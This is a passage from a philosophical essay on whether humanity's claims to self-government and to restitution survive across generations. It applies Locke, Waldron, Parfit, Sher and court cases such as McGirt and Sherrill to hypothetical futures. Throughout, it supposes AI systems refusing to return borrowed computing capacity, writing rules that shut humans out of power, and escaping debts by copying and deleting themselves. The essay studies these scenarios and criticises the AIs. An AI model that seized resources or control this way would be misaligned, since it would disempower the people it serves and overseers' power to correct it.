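John Locke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Waldron about how long a claim to self-government lasts. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that even a conqueror who wins a just war gains power only over the people who fought unjustly against him, and not over their children, because everyone is born with a right to personal freedom and a right to inherit. In section 192, he says that the descendants of people forced to accept a conqueror's government "have always a right to shake it off" until their rulers give them a form of government that they willingly choose.

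Locke's example was the Christian Greeks, who he thought could justly throw off Ottoman rule whenever they had the chance, even though the Ottomans had by then held Constantinople for more than two centuries. He believed each generation acquired the right anew at birth, so it had no time to fade. If he is right, a person born in year 39 has as strong a claim to self-government as someone who remembers year 0.

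Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Locke weakens the requirement of consent by saying that anyone who owns land in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its government. A defender of AI rule could argue that people in year 40 consent in this way because they regularly use AI-run roads. But in section 192 Locke denies that people under a forced government can count as consenting before they are free to choose their government, or at least have standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely agreed. Using AI-run roads when there are no others wouldn't meet that condition.

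Locke's view applies most directly to history C, if shutting people out of the rules resembles conquest. In history A nobody forced a government on anyone, but Locke also held that a father can't bind his children by any agreement he makes. By his reasoning, the claim to self-government survives the passage of time and the agreements of earlier generations.

Waldron could reply that Muslim families had lived alongside Locke's Greeks for generations and hadn't consented to a Greek government. Locke's argument explains why the Greeks needn't obey the Sultan, but it doesn't give them a right to rule their Muslim neighbours without consent. Similarly, people could cite section 192 to justify throwing off the authority of AI systems, but if those systems were persons, people would need another argument for ruling them.

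### Sharing as a new community

The Muslim neighbours raise the question of what happens after the conqueror's authority ends. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to form a common legal order. Waldron's idea that such neighbours should share resources as a new community comes from this argument. In his later work on sovereignty, Waldron prefers to define the sovereign people as everyone in the territory rather than as one ethnic group.

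Under this proposal, neither the earlier inhabitants nor the party now in power has any special right to govern. In a new community, nobody would get 95 per cent of the votes for holding 95 per cent of the energy and computing capacity. If AI minds belonged to the community, neither humans nor AI minds could justly govern it alone.

So a claim to self-government may be a claim to exclusive human control, in which humans make all the rules, or to an equal say, in which humans take part as equals with any AI minds that belong to the community. If AI systems have no moral status, the two claims are the same, because only humans would then belong to the community. The table assumes that AI minds do have moral status.

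| Argument | Exclusive human control | An equal say |
|---|---|---|
| AI minds need resources | Survives, except over any domain they need for governing themselves | Survives |
| Humans can't run a modern state | Has to wait until people can supervise its services | Survives, since voters needn't run anything |
| Locke on conquered peoples | Survives over human affairs but not over AI minds | Survives |
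| Kant on living side by side | Ends | Belongs to every member |

Exclusive control is therefore much more fragile. But the Kantian argument applies only to people who can't avoid each other, and AI systems might not meet that condition. Digital minds could move far from any human settlement, and both sides might be better off governing themselves separately. They would still need common rules about energy and security.

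Kant himself considered how people came to live together. In the same book he insisted that newcomers needed a contract to settle on land that herders or hunters depended on, and mustn't take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance to get it. He rejected the excuse that taking the land by force would bring civilisation to its inhabitants. Timothy Waligore has defended a version of the Kantian principle on which fair terms of sharing depend partly on how the parties became neighbours, which leaves room for treaties and shared sovereignty. He and Meyer suggest that indigenous peoples can arguably claim priority in setting constitutional terms. So in history C, humans might claim the leading part in drafting a constitution even if they had no right to govern alone under it.

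They would have good reason to want that part, because an equal say could be worth very little. With 10 billion humans and 4.8 trillion digital minds, one vote per mind would give humans about one vote in 480. Anyone who could afford the hardware could also win the next election by making more voters. An equal say would have to mean either equality between the two populations, perhaps with separate assemblies that each had to approve a law, or a limit on how many copies could vote.

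Separate assemblies would protect humans from new laws they opposed. But when the assemblies disagreed, the old laws would stay in force, and in history C those laws shut people out. If the human assembly could only block laws, the AI systems could keep the 95 units for as long as they liked. A constitution for year 40 would therefore have to repeal the laws that shut people out before it gave either side a veto.

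## Who would hold the claim generations later, and what could they still be owed?

In year 40, most of the people who lent the 50 units in history B could still ask for them back. By year 140, the people asking would be their great-grandchildren, who lent nothing. The AI systems could answer that they never borrowed anything from these people. Even if that answer failed, AI minds might by then need the units so badly that nobody would have a right to get them back, and the great-grandchildren would have to ask for something else.

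### People who would not have been born

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the non-identity problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The problem is that some people exist only because of a past wrong, so the wrong doesn't seem to have made them worse off. Everyone comes from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

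A refusal to return half of the world's energy and computing capacity would change at least as much. If the loan had ended on time in year 20, people would have taken other jobs, moved to other towns, met other partners and had other children. A woman born in year 30 may be poorer than the people who would have been born in that world, but she wouldn't have been one of them. By the usual test, the refusal harmed her only if she would have been better off without it. As long as her life is worth living, it seems she wouldn't have been.

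Meyer points out in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution* that the problem doesn't arise for victims who are still alive. Everyone over 20 in year 40 was alive when the AI systems refused, so the problem would then concern only children and teenagers, though a century later it would concern almost everybody.

Meyer also proposes a different test, under which an act harms someone if it causes her life to fall below a fixed standard, whatever would have happened otherwise. This test would support a claim by a child who went hungry because humans held too few units, but not by people who had lost control and still lived comfortably, the condition Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

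*Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht, 2025) raises a more general objection. Stealing a bicycle rarely pushes its owner below any minimum standard of living, yet the thief obviously owes something. If the standard is raised until every setback counts as a harm, a man who tramples a woman's prize lawn while saving her from drowning will owe her for the grass.

### A new wrong in every generation

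A better reply relies on what the wrongdoer did after the child came into existence. In *Transgenerational Compensation*, Sher (2005) argues that failing to compensate the victim of a wrong is a further wrong, which can harm the victim's children. Suppose the AI systems owe a lender compensation, and she has a daughter in year 30. If they had paid the lender in year 31, the same daughter would have grown up in a richer household, so their failure to pay harmed a child who already existed. The same argument doesn't work for a payment missed in year 28, because paying then might have led to the birth of a different child. If the AI systems still haven't paid when the daughter has a son, the failure harms him too, and the same reasoning applies to each later generation.

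But making a child poorer doesn't always wrong her. If a customer doesn't pay a baker, the baker's children may eat less well, but the customer owes the money only to the baker. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, tries to complete the argument, which the philosopher Bernard Boxill had also made, by appealing to what parents owe their children. If a child has a right to her parents' support, someone who wrongly withholds the means of support from her parents interferes with her right as well as theirs. This works best for young children, and it is harder to see what a prosperous adult could claim on the same basis.

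The claim also tends to shrink. Sher's 1981 article "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" describes a promising student whom a law school rejects out of prejudice. He becomes discouraged and doesn't apply again, though he would otherwise have become a rich and eminent lawyer. The school owes him something, but not a lawyer's lifetime earnings, since he never did the work. Sher applied the same reasoning to descendants. What they would have had without the wrong depends more and more on things that they or their parents would have done but haven't. Suppose people's own choices account for half of what each generation would have passed on. A loss of 100 then supports a claim of 50 in the next generation and less than 1 in the seventh.

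Meyer accepts that such claims wane, though he thinks the effect is small when the claimants are the victims' children and grandchildren. Truccone reports that the political philosopher David Miller has also examined when the victims' response to an injustice should affect the amount owed. It would be unfair to pay a family less because it had worked hard to recover, so we can't simply deduct whatever people have achieved since.

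Descendants who claim as heirs don't have to show that they were harmed themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* treats the inheritance argument separately from the argument from harm. If a lender died in year 35 with an unpaid claim to one unit, the claim was part of her estate, and her grandson need only show that she held it and that he is her heir. It makes no difference whether he would have existed if the AI systems had paid on time. Waldron doubts that property rights based on a person's plans pass so easily to her heirs, but this doubt matters less in history B, where the right rests on a promise.

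But inheritance would distribute the claims very unevenly. After a century, some people might be heirs to eight lenders and others to none. Inheritance also can't replace what people lost when the rules in history C shut them out, because nobody can leave a vote in a will. People born later would need their own claim to self-government, as Locke thought they had.

### Groups that outlive their members

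If the lender was a group that still exists, nobody has to trace heirs. The philosopher Janna Thompson argues that nations make treaties and other commitments that they expect later generations to keep. A generation that expects this of its successors must honour its predecessors' promises and repair their wrongs. The group can hold claims across generations just as it holds obligations.

Daniel Butt, a political theorist, adds that generations overlap, though writers on old injustices often picture one leaving before the next enters, so that the living seem to have no part in what the dead did. Some people alive at the time of a wrong are still running the country when the next generation starts to vote. If the country never pays what it owes, each generation in turn takes part in the failure to pay. In history B the borrowers might never be replaced, since an AI system could in principle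 run for centuries.

Truccone summarises an objection by David Heyd, who argues that appealing to groups doesn't avoid the non-identity problem. A group can owe its existence to a wrong just as a person can. The organisations that now represent Maori in New Zealand's cities might never have formed if Maori had kept their land. Humanity existed before year 0, so this difficulty doesn't arise for it. But if a group's losses matter only because its members are worse off, one still has to say which members the refusal made worse off, and the non-identity problem comes back.

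If the group holds a right of its own, its claim doesn't depend on showing that its present members would have been better off. A university can demand repayment of a loan it made in 1920 without showing that any present student would have been richer. Waldron accepts something like this for Maori land. He doesn't think the deaths of individual members ended the claim, because tribes owned the land and still exist.

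Waldron is more doubtful about groups that keep their name while their character changes. Maori tribes once fed their members, partly by fishing. Many Maori now live in cities, and paid work and the welfare state provide for them instead. Waldron asks whether fishing rights unjustly taken in the nineteenth century should go back to tribes that no longer feed their members, and whether the newer urban organisations should get a share. The philosopher Kerstin Reibold replies that the tribes still give their members a culture and a community, and may need land or income to do so.

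Waldron's doubt has some force when a group held the right because of the job it did, but much less when the claim is a debt. If a typewriter maker lent money and then switched to making computers, the borrower would still have to repay the loan.

Samuel Wheeler, an American philosopher, argues more broadly in *Reparations Reconstructed* that the appeal to wronged groups produces far too many victims and always makes the same person both victim and wrongdoer. He also thinks it lets interested parties create victims by acting together, and that it allows a further injustice to a group to wipe out the group's right to reparations. The objection that victims are also wrongdoers applies to history C, where some humans would probably have helped to write the rules or owned shares in the companies that gained. A fair scheme could pay those people less, but it couldn't reasonably deny payment to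 everyone else because a few had profited.

### Would humanity still be the same group?

Thompson's argument fits humanity badly because humanity has no parliament or list of members and has never signed a contract. But international law does give it a kind of property. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) vests the rights to minerals under the deep ocean in "mankind as a whole" and creates an international authority to act on its behalf. So humanity can hold a right if someone has the power to exercise it for everyone.

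Humanity often wouldn't need to make the claim as a group. The lenders in history B would be countries, companies and pension funds, and each could demand its own share back. In history C the rules shut people out because they were human, so every human being has a complaint, whether or not humanity is organised well enough to make one.

By year 140 it might be unclear who counted as human. Suppose 4 in 10 people were uploads, minds copied from detailed scans of human brains and run on computers, and many of the others had altered genes or brain implants. The AI systems could say that the humanity that made the loan no longer existed.

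Countries survive this kind of change all the time. An immigrant who became a citizen last week shares in the national debt and in whatever other countries owe the nation. If humans accepted modified people and uploads as members who carried on the same institutions, the group would plausibly have continued. A break in continuity would damage the claim more. Suppose the last biological humans died, and fifty years later a company built minds from some archived brain scans. Those minds could hardly claim to be the group that made the loan, although some of them might be its heirs. Waldron's question about function doesn't help the AI systems much here, since people who run on computers have at least as much use for energy and computing capacity as biological humans do.

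Uploading could remove the problem of passing claims down through generations. If an upload is the same person as the human whose brain was scanned, a woman who lent one unit in year 0 could ask for it back herself in year 140. If the upload is a new person with her memories, she could still name it as her heir in her will.

If claimants could copy themselves, there would need to be a rule for how the copies share a claim. When an heir has already died, inheritance law in many places lets that heir's children divide the share between them. If copies were treated the same way, a lender who copied herself nine times would leave ten minds with a tenth of her claim each, so nobody could enlarge a claim by copying themselves.

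If humans and AI minds eventually formed a single community, the AI systems could still owe humans a debt. They might argue that a community can't owe a debt to itself, and the law does end some debts this way, as when a tenant inherits the house and stops owing rent. But belonging to one community doesn't merge its members' property, and citizens of the same country still owe each other money. The argument would also make Wheeler's worry real, because pushing people to modify themselves or merge with AI would become a way to escape a debt. That seems a good reason to judge humanity's continuity by descent and membership instead of biology.

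### Redress without return

Suppose somebody does hold the claim in year 140, but need has ended the right to get the units back. The philosopher Caleb Harrison argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that the holder can still be owed a good deal. By reparation he means redress that a wrongdoer gives the injured party, which may include payment, an apology or reforms. He thinks Waldron wrote about reparation although Waldron's argument applied only to restitution.

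Different parties can owe these remedies. If the AI systems had sold 10 of the 50 units to a company that knew nothing about the loan, the company would have to return them if the right to restitution still stood, because it held them. The AI systems would owe reparation, because they had done the wrong. Harrison thinks nobody else can discharge that duty. If a foundation gave humans 50 new units out of kindness, they would have recovered what they lost, but the AI systems would still owe them reparation.

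Present need seldom rules out every form of redress. Harrison suggests that a state unable to return land might reserve government posts for the dispossessed group, pay into a fund, or help its members buy their old land as it comes up for sale. AI systems that couldn't hand over units in year 40 could likewise give humans the first right to buy any that became available. If any transfer would cause deaths, they could still apologise. Harrison adds that reparation can proceed in stages, with an apology and reforms first and a transfer of land when circumstances allow.

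His account gives weaker support to the claims of people born later, because he makes injury a condition of reparation. In one of his cases, resources on the small planet run down until every group lives at subsistence level, which would have happened even without the theft. He concludes that the victims' descendants have no claim to reparation, because no available course of events would have left them better off. The non-identity problem could extend that conclusion to nearly everyone born after a large injustice, including people who are poor because of it.

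### Claims that rest on the wrong itself

Lambrecht therefore drops the condition. On his view, a person can claim redress if an act wronged her, whether or not it left her worse off. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man lets himself into a stranger's house, sleeps in the bed and leaves without the owner ever finding out. The man has wronged the owner without doing him any damage.

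Lambrecht has a second reason for not basing claims on injuries. After several generations, it's very hard to show that a particular wrong caused a particular person's poverty, since other events might have produced it anyway. The humans in history B might have wasted the units in year 25 if they had got them back in year 20. A looser test, on which a wrong only has to contribute to an injury, makes people answerable for too much. Suppose someone parks across a neighbour's drive, and the neighbour has to take a bus that terrorists then attack. The parked car contributed to the neighbour's injuries, but its owner doesn't owe compensation for them. Lambrecht argues that if claims rest on wrongs, doubts about causes no longer decide whether anyone has a claim.

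He combines this with Harrison's distinction. Supersession may rule out returning the thing, but someone still did wrong, so other redress remains due. This is a convincing reply to supersession, but it answers the non-identity problem only if an act can wrong people who aren't born yet. For that claim, Lambrecht relies on other writers without endorsing the details of their arguments. One of them, Rahul Kumar, argues that slavery in the United States treated Black people as a type of person with inferior status, and so wronged everyone of that type, including those born later. Lambrecht also cites Sanderson, who argues that colonial governments violated indigenous peoples' right to develop their own institutions, and that people living today still have that right.

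History C fits both arguments well. Its rules excluded humans for being human, which treated a whole type of person as unfit to take part. The rules were as insulting to a child born in year 139 as to the adults of year 1, and they still applied to that child.

In history B, the strength of a person's claim depends on when they were born. A woman born in year 30 lived for ten years while the AI systems wrongfully held 50 units that they owed to her community. She doesn't need Kumar's argument, because the refusal continued after her birth. A man born in year 45 has a weaker claim. In year 40 the AI systems returned 35 units, as they should have, and their need entitles them to keep using the other 15, so nobody has wrongfully withheld a unit during his lifetime. A broken loan also isn't obviously an insult to every future human, since a borrower may refuse to repay out of greed without thinking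 its creditors inferior.

If the AI systems hadn't paid the compensation that had built up before year 40, he could still complain, but only if he is an heir or belongs to a group that is owed it. Lambrecht limits his argument to individuals' claims, so he doesn't identify such a group. His view removes injury as an obstacle, but this man's claim would still depend almost entirely on the older question of who inherits.

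Critics of arguments like Lambrecht's say that people born because of a wrong would gladly have waived their rights against it, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. A surgeon doesn't wrong an unconscious patient by operating if the patient would obviously have agreed. Lambrecht answers that rights exist so that their holders can decide for themselves. He also says that descendants have strong moral reasons not to consent to terrible wrongs against their ancestors. This second answer is much stronger for slavery than for an unpaid loan. A woman born in year 30 might well accept that the loan went unpaid if she wouldn't exist otherwise, so in history B the reply to the critics has to rely mostly on the first answer.

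### How much of the right ends, and for how long

Meyer and Waligore think the word "supersession" misleads people into supposing that nothing remains of the old right. They separate how much of the right ends from how long it stays ended. Supersession is partial if some of the right remains, as when need allowed the AI systems to keep only 15 of the 50 units in year 40. Dormant supersession lasts only as long as the changed circumstances, so F would have to leave G's waterhole if a new one appeared nearby. Supersession is final if the right can't revive. They suggest this could happen at the waterhole if everyone had become attached to it over generations and expelling anyone would be wrong.

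An AI mind's needs, or its attachment to particular machines, would rarely make supersession final. A century of human reliance on the arrangement might be a better argument for finality in year 140, but returning the units slowly could probably address most of that concern.

The philosopher Julio Montero goes further, arguing that F may gain the use of G's water but not ownership of it, and may also owe G compensation. Montero, a former chair of Amnesty International in Argentina, was involved in a dispute over the land of the Qom people there. He thinks Argentina should respect the rights that indigenous peoples held before colonisation, as long as everyone in the territory gets a minimum of justice, including having their basic needs met.

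Waldron rejects the idea that the newcomers' rights must always count for less because they once did wrong or because someone else owned the place first. If both groups really have equal claims to the last waterhole, he sees no reason to give F a smaller share. That is fair to F's children, who did nothing wrong, but it doesn't show that they own the waterhole.

Reibold takes the rights that make up ownership one at a time and asks whether returning each one would leave anyone without the basics. Undeveloped land can usually go back entirely. Where settlers' descendants live in flats that belong to rich landlords, the tenants should stay, but the rent could go to the indigenous owners, with a cap so that nobody has to leave. A family that has made wine for generations should keep using its vineyard. If the children take up other work and want to sell, the reason for protecting their use has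 gone, and the indigenous owners should get the right to use the land back as well.

By this method, AI minds would be treated like the tenants and could stay on the machines they run on. The AI systems could return outright the machines that only trade shares or place advertisements, because nobody's life depends directly on them.

Reibold also ranks the ties people have to land. Ties based only on income are easy to replace, and shareholders usually have the weakest claim. Cultural ties last longest, and she gives more weight to minorities' cultural ties because losing a place can damage a small culture more than a large one. Humans would be a small minority in a world with trillions of digital minds, so they might have a strong claim to particular cities, burial grounds and farms even after their claim to most of the computing capacity had lapsed.

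### What the AI systems would still owe in history B

In a 2022 reply to his critics, Waldron separated compensation from restitution more clearly than he had before. He says supersession can end a claim to get a thing back but doesn't apply to compensation for the wrong. Some of that compensation is for the original act, like damages for a broken window, and more becomes due for as long as the wrongdoer wrongfully keeps the thing. Unpaid compensation also accrues something like interest. After supersession, keeping the thing is no longer unjust, so no further compensation becomes due for keeping it, but the amount already owed remains due and can keep accruing interest.

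In history B, 50 units were withheld for 20 years, so the lost use is 1,000 unit-years. The AI minds' need in year 40 doesn't reduce that debt, because nothing that happens in year 40 can make the previous 20 years of withholding just.

This way of measuring the loss avoids guessing how rich people would have been. Waldron has argued that nobody can know what victims would have done without an injustice, and Sher's example of the law student shows how quickly such guesses lose their value. The use of a thing has a price whatever the owner would have done with it. Lord Halsbury, an English judge, thought it absurd in 1900 that someone who took a chair out of a room for a year could pay less by showing that the owner didn't usually sit in it. Likewise, valuing the 50 units doesn't require knowing whether humans would have used them wisely.

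Converting the loss into a payment is harder. If a unit's output grew steadily until it was thirty times as high in year 40 as in year 0, a unit of year 40 could produce the output that humans missed in about 480 years. Handing over 1,000 unit-years of modern capacity would therefore give them about twice what they missed. But they also had to wait, and if the debt earned interest at the rate at which output grew, about 9 per cent a year, it would come to the full 1,000 unit-years. People who thought 9 per cent too generous could argue for a figure between 480 and 1,000 without disputing that the AI systems owed something.

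The AI systems might be unable to repay the debt in year 40, because after returning 35 units they need all 60 that they have left. Repayment would then have to wait until they had units to spare. If better chips later cut the minds' needs to 40 units, the AI systems would return the remaining 15 and could spare 5 of the 45 they had bought. Lending those 5 to humans without charge would repay the debt of 1,000 unit-years in two centuries. If the debt carried interest of even half a per cent a year, the 5 units would cover only the interest, so the AI systems would never finish repaying it.

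They could make restitution faster by working. Minds that are running anyway could spend some of their time designing medicines or teaching people to supervise the power grid. But it would be wrong to force minds created after year 40 to work off a debt they had no part in creating.

The total owed depends heavily on whether need gives the AI systems ownership of the 15 units or only the use of them. On Waldron's account, keeping the units after year 40 is just and adds nothing to the debt. If Montero is right that users may owe compensation to owners, and the rate is the full value of the use, the AI systems owe another 15 unit-years every year. By year 140 that would come to 1,500 unit-years, more than the original debt.

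Meyer and Waligore think Waldron's account produces many more claims about the past than he realises, and that this conflicts with his view that justice should look mainly to the present. They have a point, because a people that lost its land for a century before supersession could claim a century of rent, which might be worth more than the land. Paying it could hurt the same innocent people whom supersession was meant to protect. The sensible response is to limit how fast the debt must be paid, as courts do with people who can't pay a fine at once. Some courts have refused damages as well as land because a claim came so late, but lateness is a different objection from changed circumstances.

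### Who would pay, and what the dead could still claim

The AI minds of year 140 might say that they hadn't refused anything, since most of them were copies made later. Meyer argues that lasting legal persons, usually states, can owe compensation for what their earlier members did in their name, and that present members may have a civic duty to support the payments. In the same way, a company that held the 50 units would still owe the debt after replacing every AI system it ran. If no company or state owed the debt, it would have to pass with the property, as an estate pays its creditors before its heirs. Otherwise an AI system could escape its debt by copying itself, passing its holdings to the copy and deleting the original.

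Some lenders would have died before anyone repaid them. Meyer thinks the living can have duties towards the dead even if the dead no longer exist and can't be harmed. A promise to a dying friend still binds after the friend's death, because everyone has reasons to want people to be able to trust such promises. He argues that people also owe the dead the reputation they deserve, and that public remembrance can help provide it. Waldron has also always held that remembrance and symbolic compensation can remain due after supersession.

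In history B that would mean an honest public record that humans had lent the units, asked for them back on time and been refused. An apology would be worth less if the AI systems had been trained to apologise readily. The record would matter more if AI systems wrote most of what people read, because descendants who believed their ancestors had sold all 95 units, as in history A, wouldn't know they had a claim.

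## What has happened to old claims in disputes over land and sovereignty?

By year 140, the loan in history B would be 120 years overdue. Courts and governments have dealt with claims that old and older from peoples who lost land or independence. Judges ask whether the law still gives the claimant a remedy, and rarely ask Waldron's question of whether the present situation is still unjust. A claimant can lose a remedy under several legal doctrines.

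### How owners lose by waiting

Adverse possession can turn a long-term occupier into an owner. The occupation must be open, continuous and without the owner's permission, and it must last for a fixed period, which is ten years in New York. An English dispute over this rule closely resembles history B. The Graham family had an agreement to graze animals on a development company's 23 hectares in Berkshire. The agreement ran out at the end of 1983 and the company refused to renew it, but the Grahams went on using the land, and twelve years later it was theirs. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights decided, by ten votes to seven, that the company's loss of the land hadn't violated its right to property.

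If the same rule covered computing capacity, the AI systems' twelve years would begin in year 20, when their permission ended, and they would own the 50 units by year 32. Asking for the land back wouldn't have saved the company, which needed to sue or get the Grahams to acknowledge its title in writing. Parliament has since made it much harder to lose registered land this way, because the owner now usually gets a warning and a chance to object.

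Prescription is the gain or loss of rights through the passage of time. In international law, it means that a state can acquire territory by governing it openly and peacefully for a long time while the state that lost it raises no objection. No treaty sets how long this takes, and international courts have rarely, if ever, relied on prescription alone. Protest matters more here than in a dispute between neighbouring landowners, because a state that keeps objecting can prevent the other from acquiring title.

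Acquiescence means staying silent when a protest would be expected, so that others can treat the silence as acceptance. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, largely because Thailand had gone decades without objecting to a map that placed the temple in Cambodia.

Laches is the loss of a remedy through unreasonable delay that has harmed the other side. It has no fixed period. A judge asks whether it would be unfair to grant the remedy now, given what people have done in the meantime. This makes laches look much like supersession, except that supersession makes the present holding just, whereas laches only stops the court from granting a remedy.

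### The Oneidas and the Cayugas

The Oneidas, one of the Iroquois nations, once held about six million acres in what is now New York State. In 1788 they ceded all but about 300,000 acres, which they reserved for themselves. Congress banned the sale of tribal land without federal consent in 1790, but New York kept buying it, and by 1920 the Oneidas had 32 acres left. In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida Indian Nation bought back several plots in the city of Sherrill at market prices. It argued that it had regained its old sovereignty over them and so owed the city no property tax.

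The Supreme Court rejected this by eight votes to one in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the Oneidas had waited too long, and that New York and its towns had governed the area for two centuries. She didn't say that the state's purchases had been lawful, and she left standing a 1985 ruling that had allowed the Oneidas to sue for damages. She also pointed out that the federal government can hold land in trust for a tribe, which exempts the land from local taxes. The government did this with about 13,000 acres in 2014, which gave the Oneidas part of what they wanted.

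The Cayugas, their neighbours, did worse. New York acquired almost all of their 64,015-acre reservation in 1795 for $1,800 a year and bought the rest in 1807 for $4,800. The federal government never explicitly ratified either deal. In 1980 the Cayugas sued for the land and for rent for the whole time they had been without it. A trial judge refused to evict the current landowners but ordered the state to pay about $248 million. Of this, $211 million was interest, which experts had estimated at anywhere from nothing to about $1.75 billion. The debt of 1,000 unit-years in history B could be disputed in the same way.

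Three months after *Sherrill*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, cancelled the whole award in *Cayuga Indian Nation of New York v. Pataki* (2005). Two of the three judges extended laches to any "disruptive" claim to possess land, and thought that a claim against tens of thousands of landowners was plainly disruptive. Because damages for trespass depend on a right to possess the land, they reasoned that laches barred the Cayugas from getting damages too. The Supreme Court had confirmed only in 1974 that federal courts could hear such claims at all, and the trial judge had found that the Cayugas weren't to blame for the delay, but the majority didn't think that finding settled the matter.

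Judge Janet Hall dissented on the damages. She argued that laches requires harm to the other side as well as delay, and should block only remedies that would cause that harm. Returning the land would disrupt many lives, but a payment by the state would not evict anyone. This is essentially Harrison's distinction between restitution and reparation. Hall has the better argument, because the State of New York bought the land and was still the same legal body in 2005, even though the taxpayers of 2005 had not bought it. The majority had a good reason to leave homeowners alone, but it also used that reason to excuse the wrongdoer from paying.

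Following that ruling, the same court relied on similar grounds to dismiss the Oneidas' claim for damages over more than 250,000 acres. The State of New York's *Brief in Opposition* defended that dismissal by citing laches, acquiescence and impossibility together. In 2021, however, the appeals court held that Congress had never abolished the Cayugas' reservation, so a village ordinance couldn't close the bingo hall they ran on land they had bought back.

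### The Creek reservation in Oklahoma

The Creeks gave up their homelands in Georgia and Alabama in the 1830s in return for land in what is now Oklahoma. The United States promised by treaty that this would be their permanent home and that they would govern themselves there. Between 1898 and 1906 Congress abolished their courts, divided the land into individual plots and took control of their schools. Many Creeks later sold their plots or lost them through fraud. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and for over a century prosecuted Creeks there as if the reservation no longer existed.

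Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation whom Oklahoma had convicted of serious sexual offences, argued that the state had no power to try him because his crimes had taken place on the Creek reservation. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Only Congress can end a reservation, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority, and it has to say so clearly. Congress had broken many promises to the Creeks, but it had never passed a law ending what remained of their reservation.

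Gorsuch gave almost no weight to what had happened since. He described how a state could exercise power over a people until it seemed normal, while landowners lost their titles until nobody remembered whose land it had been. The reservation's existence, once beyond doubt, would come to seem questionable and then far-fetched. Accepting this as proof that the reservation had ended would, he wrote, be "the rule of the strong, not the rule of law". He concluded that unlawful acts don't amend the law, even when "performed long enough and with sufficient vigor".

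Chief Justice Roberts (2020) argued in his *McGirt v. Oklahoma* dissent that Congress had ended the reservation through a series of statutes before Oklahoma became a state. He warned that the decision would create uncertainty about the state's authority over zoning, taxation, family law and other matters. Some of that uncertainty followed, as Oklahoma's courts soon applied the ruling to several other tribes' reservations. But courts also limited the disruption. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest criminal court refused to reopen convictions that were already final, and in 2022 the Supreme Court allowed the state to prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations.

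The Creeks still have a boundary within which the tribe has more authority and the state has less, but they got back no land, and private owners kept their houses. This is an unusually clear case of a claim to self-government outlasting a claim to property.

*Sherrill* and *McGirt* are hard to reconcile on their facts. Both involved old treaties and large populations that had never expected to live on a reservation, and the Creek reservation includes most of Tulsa. Ginsburg wrote *Sherrill* and joined the majority in *McGirt*, so she presumably saw no contradiction. The justices in *Sherrill* asked what remedy would be fair, which made two centuries of change relevant, whereas in *McGirt* they asked what Congress had enacted, which made a century of change almost irrelevant. An old claim evidently does better when judges decide it by what the law says than when they weigh the consequences.

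### Greek Cypriot property

Turkish troops took control of northern Cyprus in 1974, and Greek Cypriots who had fled lost access to their homes and land. Turkish Cypriot refugees and settlers from Turkey moved in. Only Turkey recognises the government there. In the 1990s the European Court of Human Rights held that the Greek Cypriots still owned their property and that Turkey was violating their rights by keeping them out.

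The European Court of Human Rights expected less of Turkey by 2010, when it decided *Takis Demopoulos and Others v Turkey*. Eight groups of owners wanted their property back after 35 years. The judges rejected the idea that a military occupation could acquire title by adverse possession. But they said that with time a title "may be emptied of any practical consequences", and that they couldn't require Turkey to evict large numbers of men, women and children. They added that redress for old injuries should not create disproportionate new wrongs.

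The court told the owners to apply first to a property commission in the north, which could return property, exchange it or pay compensation. By then the commission had concluded 85 cases and returned property to four applicants. The Cypriot government calculated that the commission had awarded between 2 and 6 per cent of what claimants were due, although the court thought these figures relied on high interest rates and speculative losses. The owners objected that Turkey would profit from its own illegality. The judges answered that property is "a material commodity" and that money can make up for its loss.

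That answer suits most of the 95 units, which are interchangeable, better than it suits a family home. One applicant had left her father's flat in Famagusta when she was two and still regarded it as the family home. The European Court of Human Rights said that she needed concrete and continuing links with the place, and that "family roots" was too vague to count. This reasoning supports Waldron's doubts about attachments that people keep alive mainly through memory and protest.

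A United Nations plan in 2004 had offered a more generous compromise. Many owners would have recovered a third of their property and received compensation for the rest. They could also have reclaimed a house they had built or had lived in for ten years. People who had greatly improved someone else's property could have kept it by paying its original value. In the vote, 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots accepted the plan, but 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots rejected it.

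Compensation can also fade in practice. In 2017 the European Court found against Turkey because the commission had taken too long over one woman's claim. A claimant who gives up hope of return for a payment needs some way to make sure the payment comes.

### The Ngāi Tahu settlement

The Ngāi Tahu tribe sold most of New Zealand's South Island to the Crown for very little, and complained almost immediately. The chief Matiaha Tiramōrehu wrote to the colonial government in 1849 to protest that it hadn't set aside the land it had promised. A series of official inquiries followed. In 1944 Parliament agreed to pay the tribe £10,000 a year for thirty years, which was meant to settle the claim, but many members didn't accept this as proper. The tribe took its claim to the Waitangi Tribunal in 1986, and the Tribunal largely upheld it in 1991.

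The final settlement became law in 1998. Ngāi Tahu received an apology from the Crown and NZ$170 million, about NZ$5 for each acre it had lost. It also received some Crown land and the right to make the first offer on much of the rest whenever the Crown wanted to sell. Private land stayed with its owners. The government also renamed the country's highest mountain Aoraki/Mount Cook. In return, the tribe accepted that its historical claims against the Crown were settled.

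Waldron has said he is sceptical of the Tribunal process and the resulting settlements. But this settlement avoided the reversion of titles he objects to, and it gave Ngāi Tahu the apology he supports and compensation that was much more than symbolic. The tribe has since built up assets worth well over a billion dollars, partly by buying and developing Crown land. Compensation for a small share of a large loss can still be valuable if the claimant can choose how to invest it.

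The history of Ngāi Tahu's claim also gives reason to doubt that old claims steadily weaken. The settlement came 149 years after the chief's letter, and the claim had much better prospects in 1998 than in 1898 because New Zealanders' attitudes had changed and the state had created a body to hear it.

### The Baltic states

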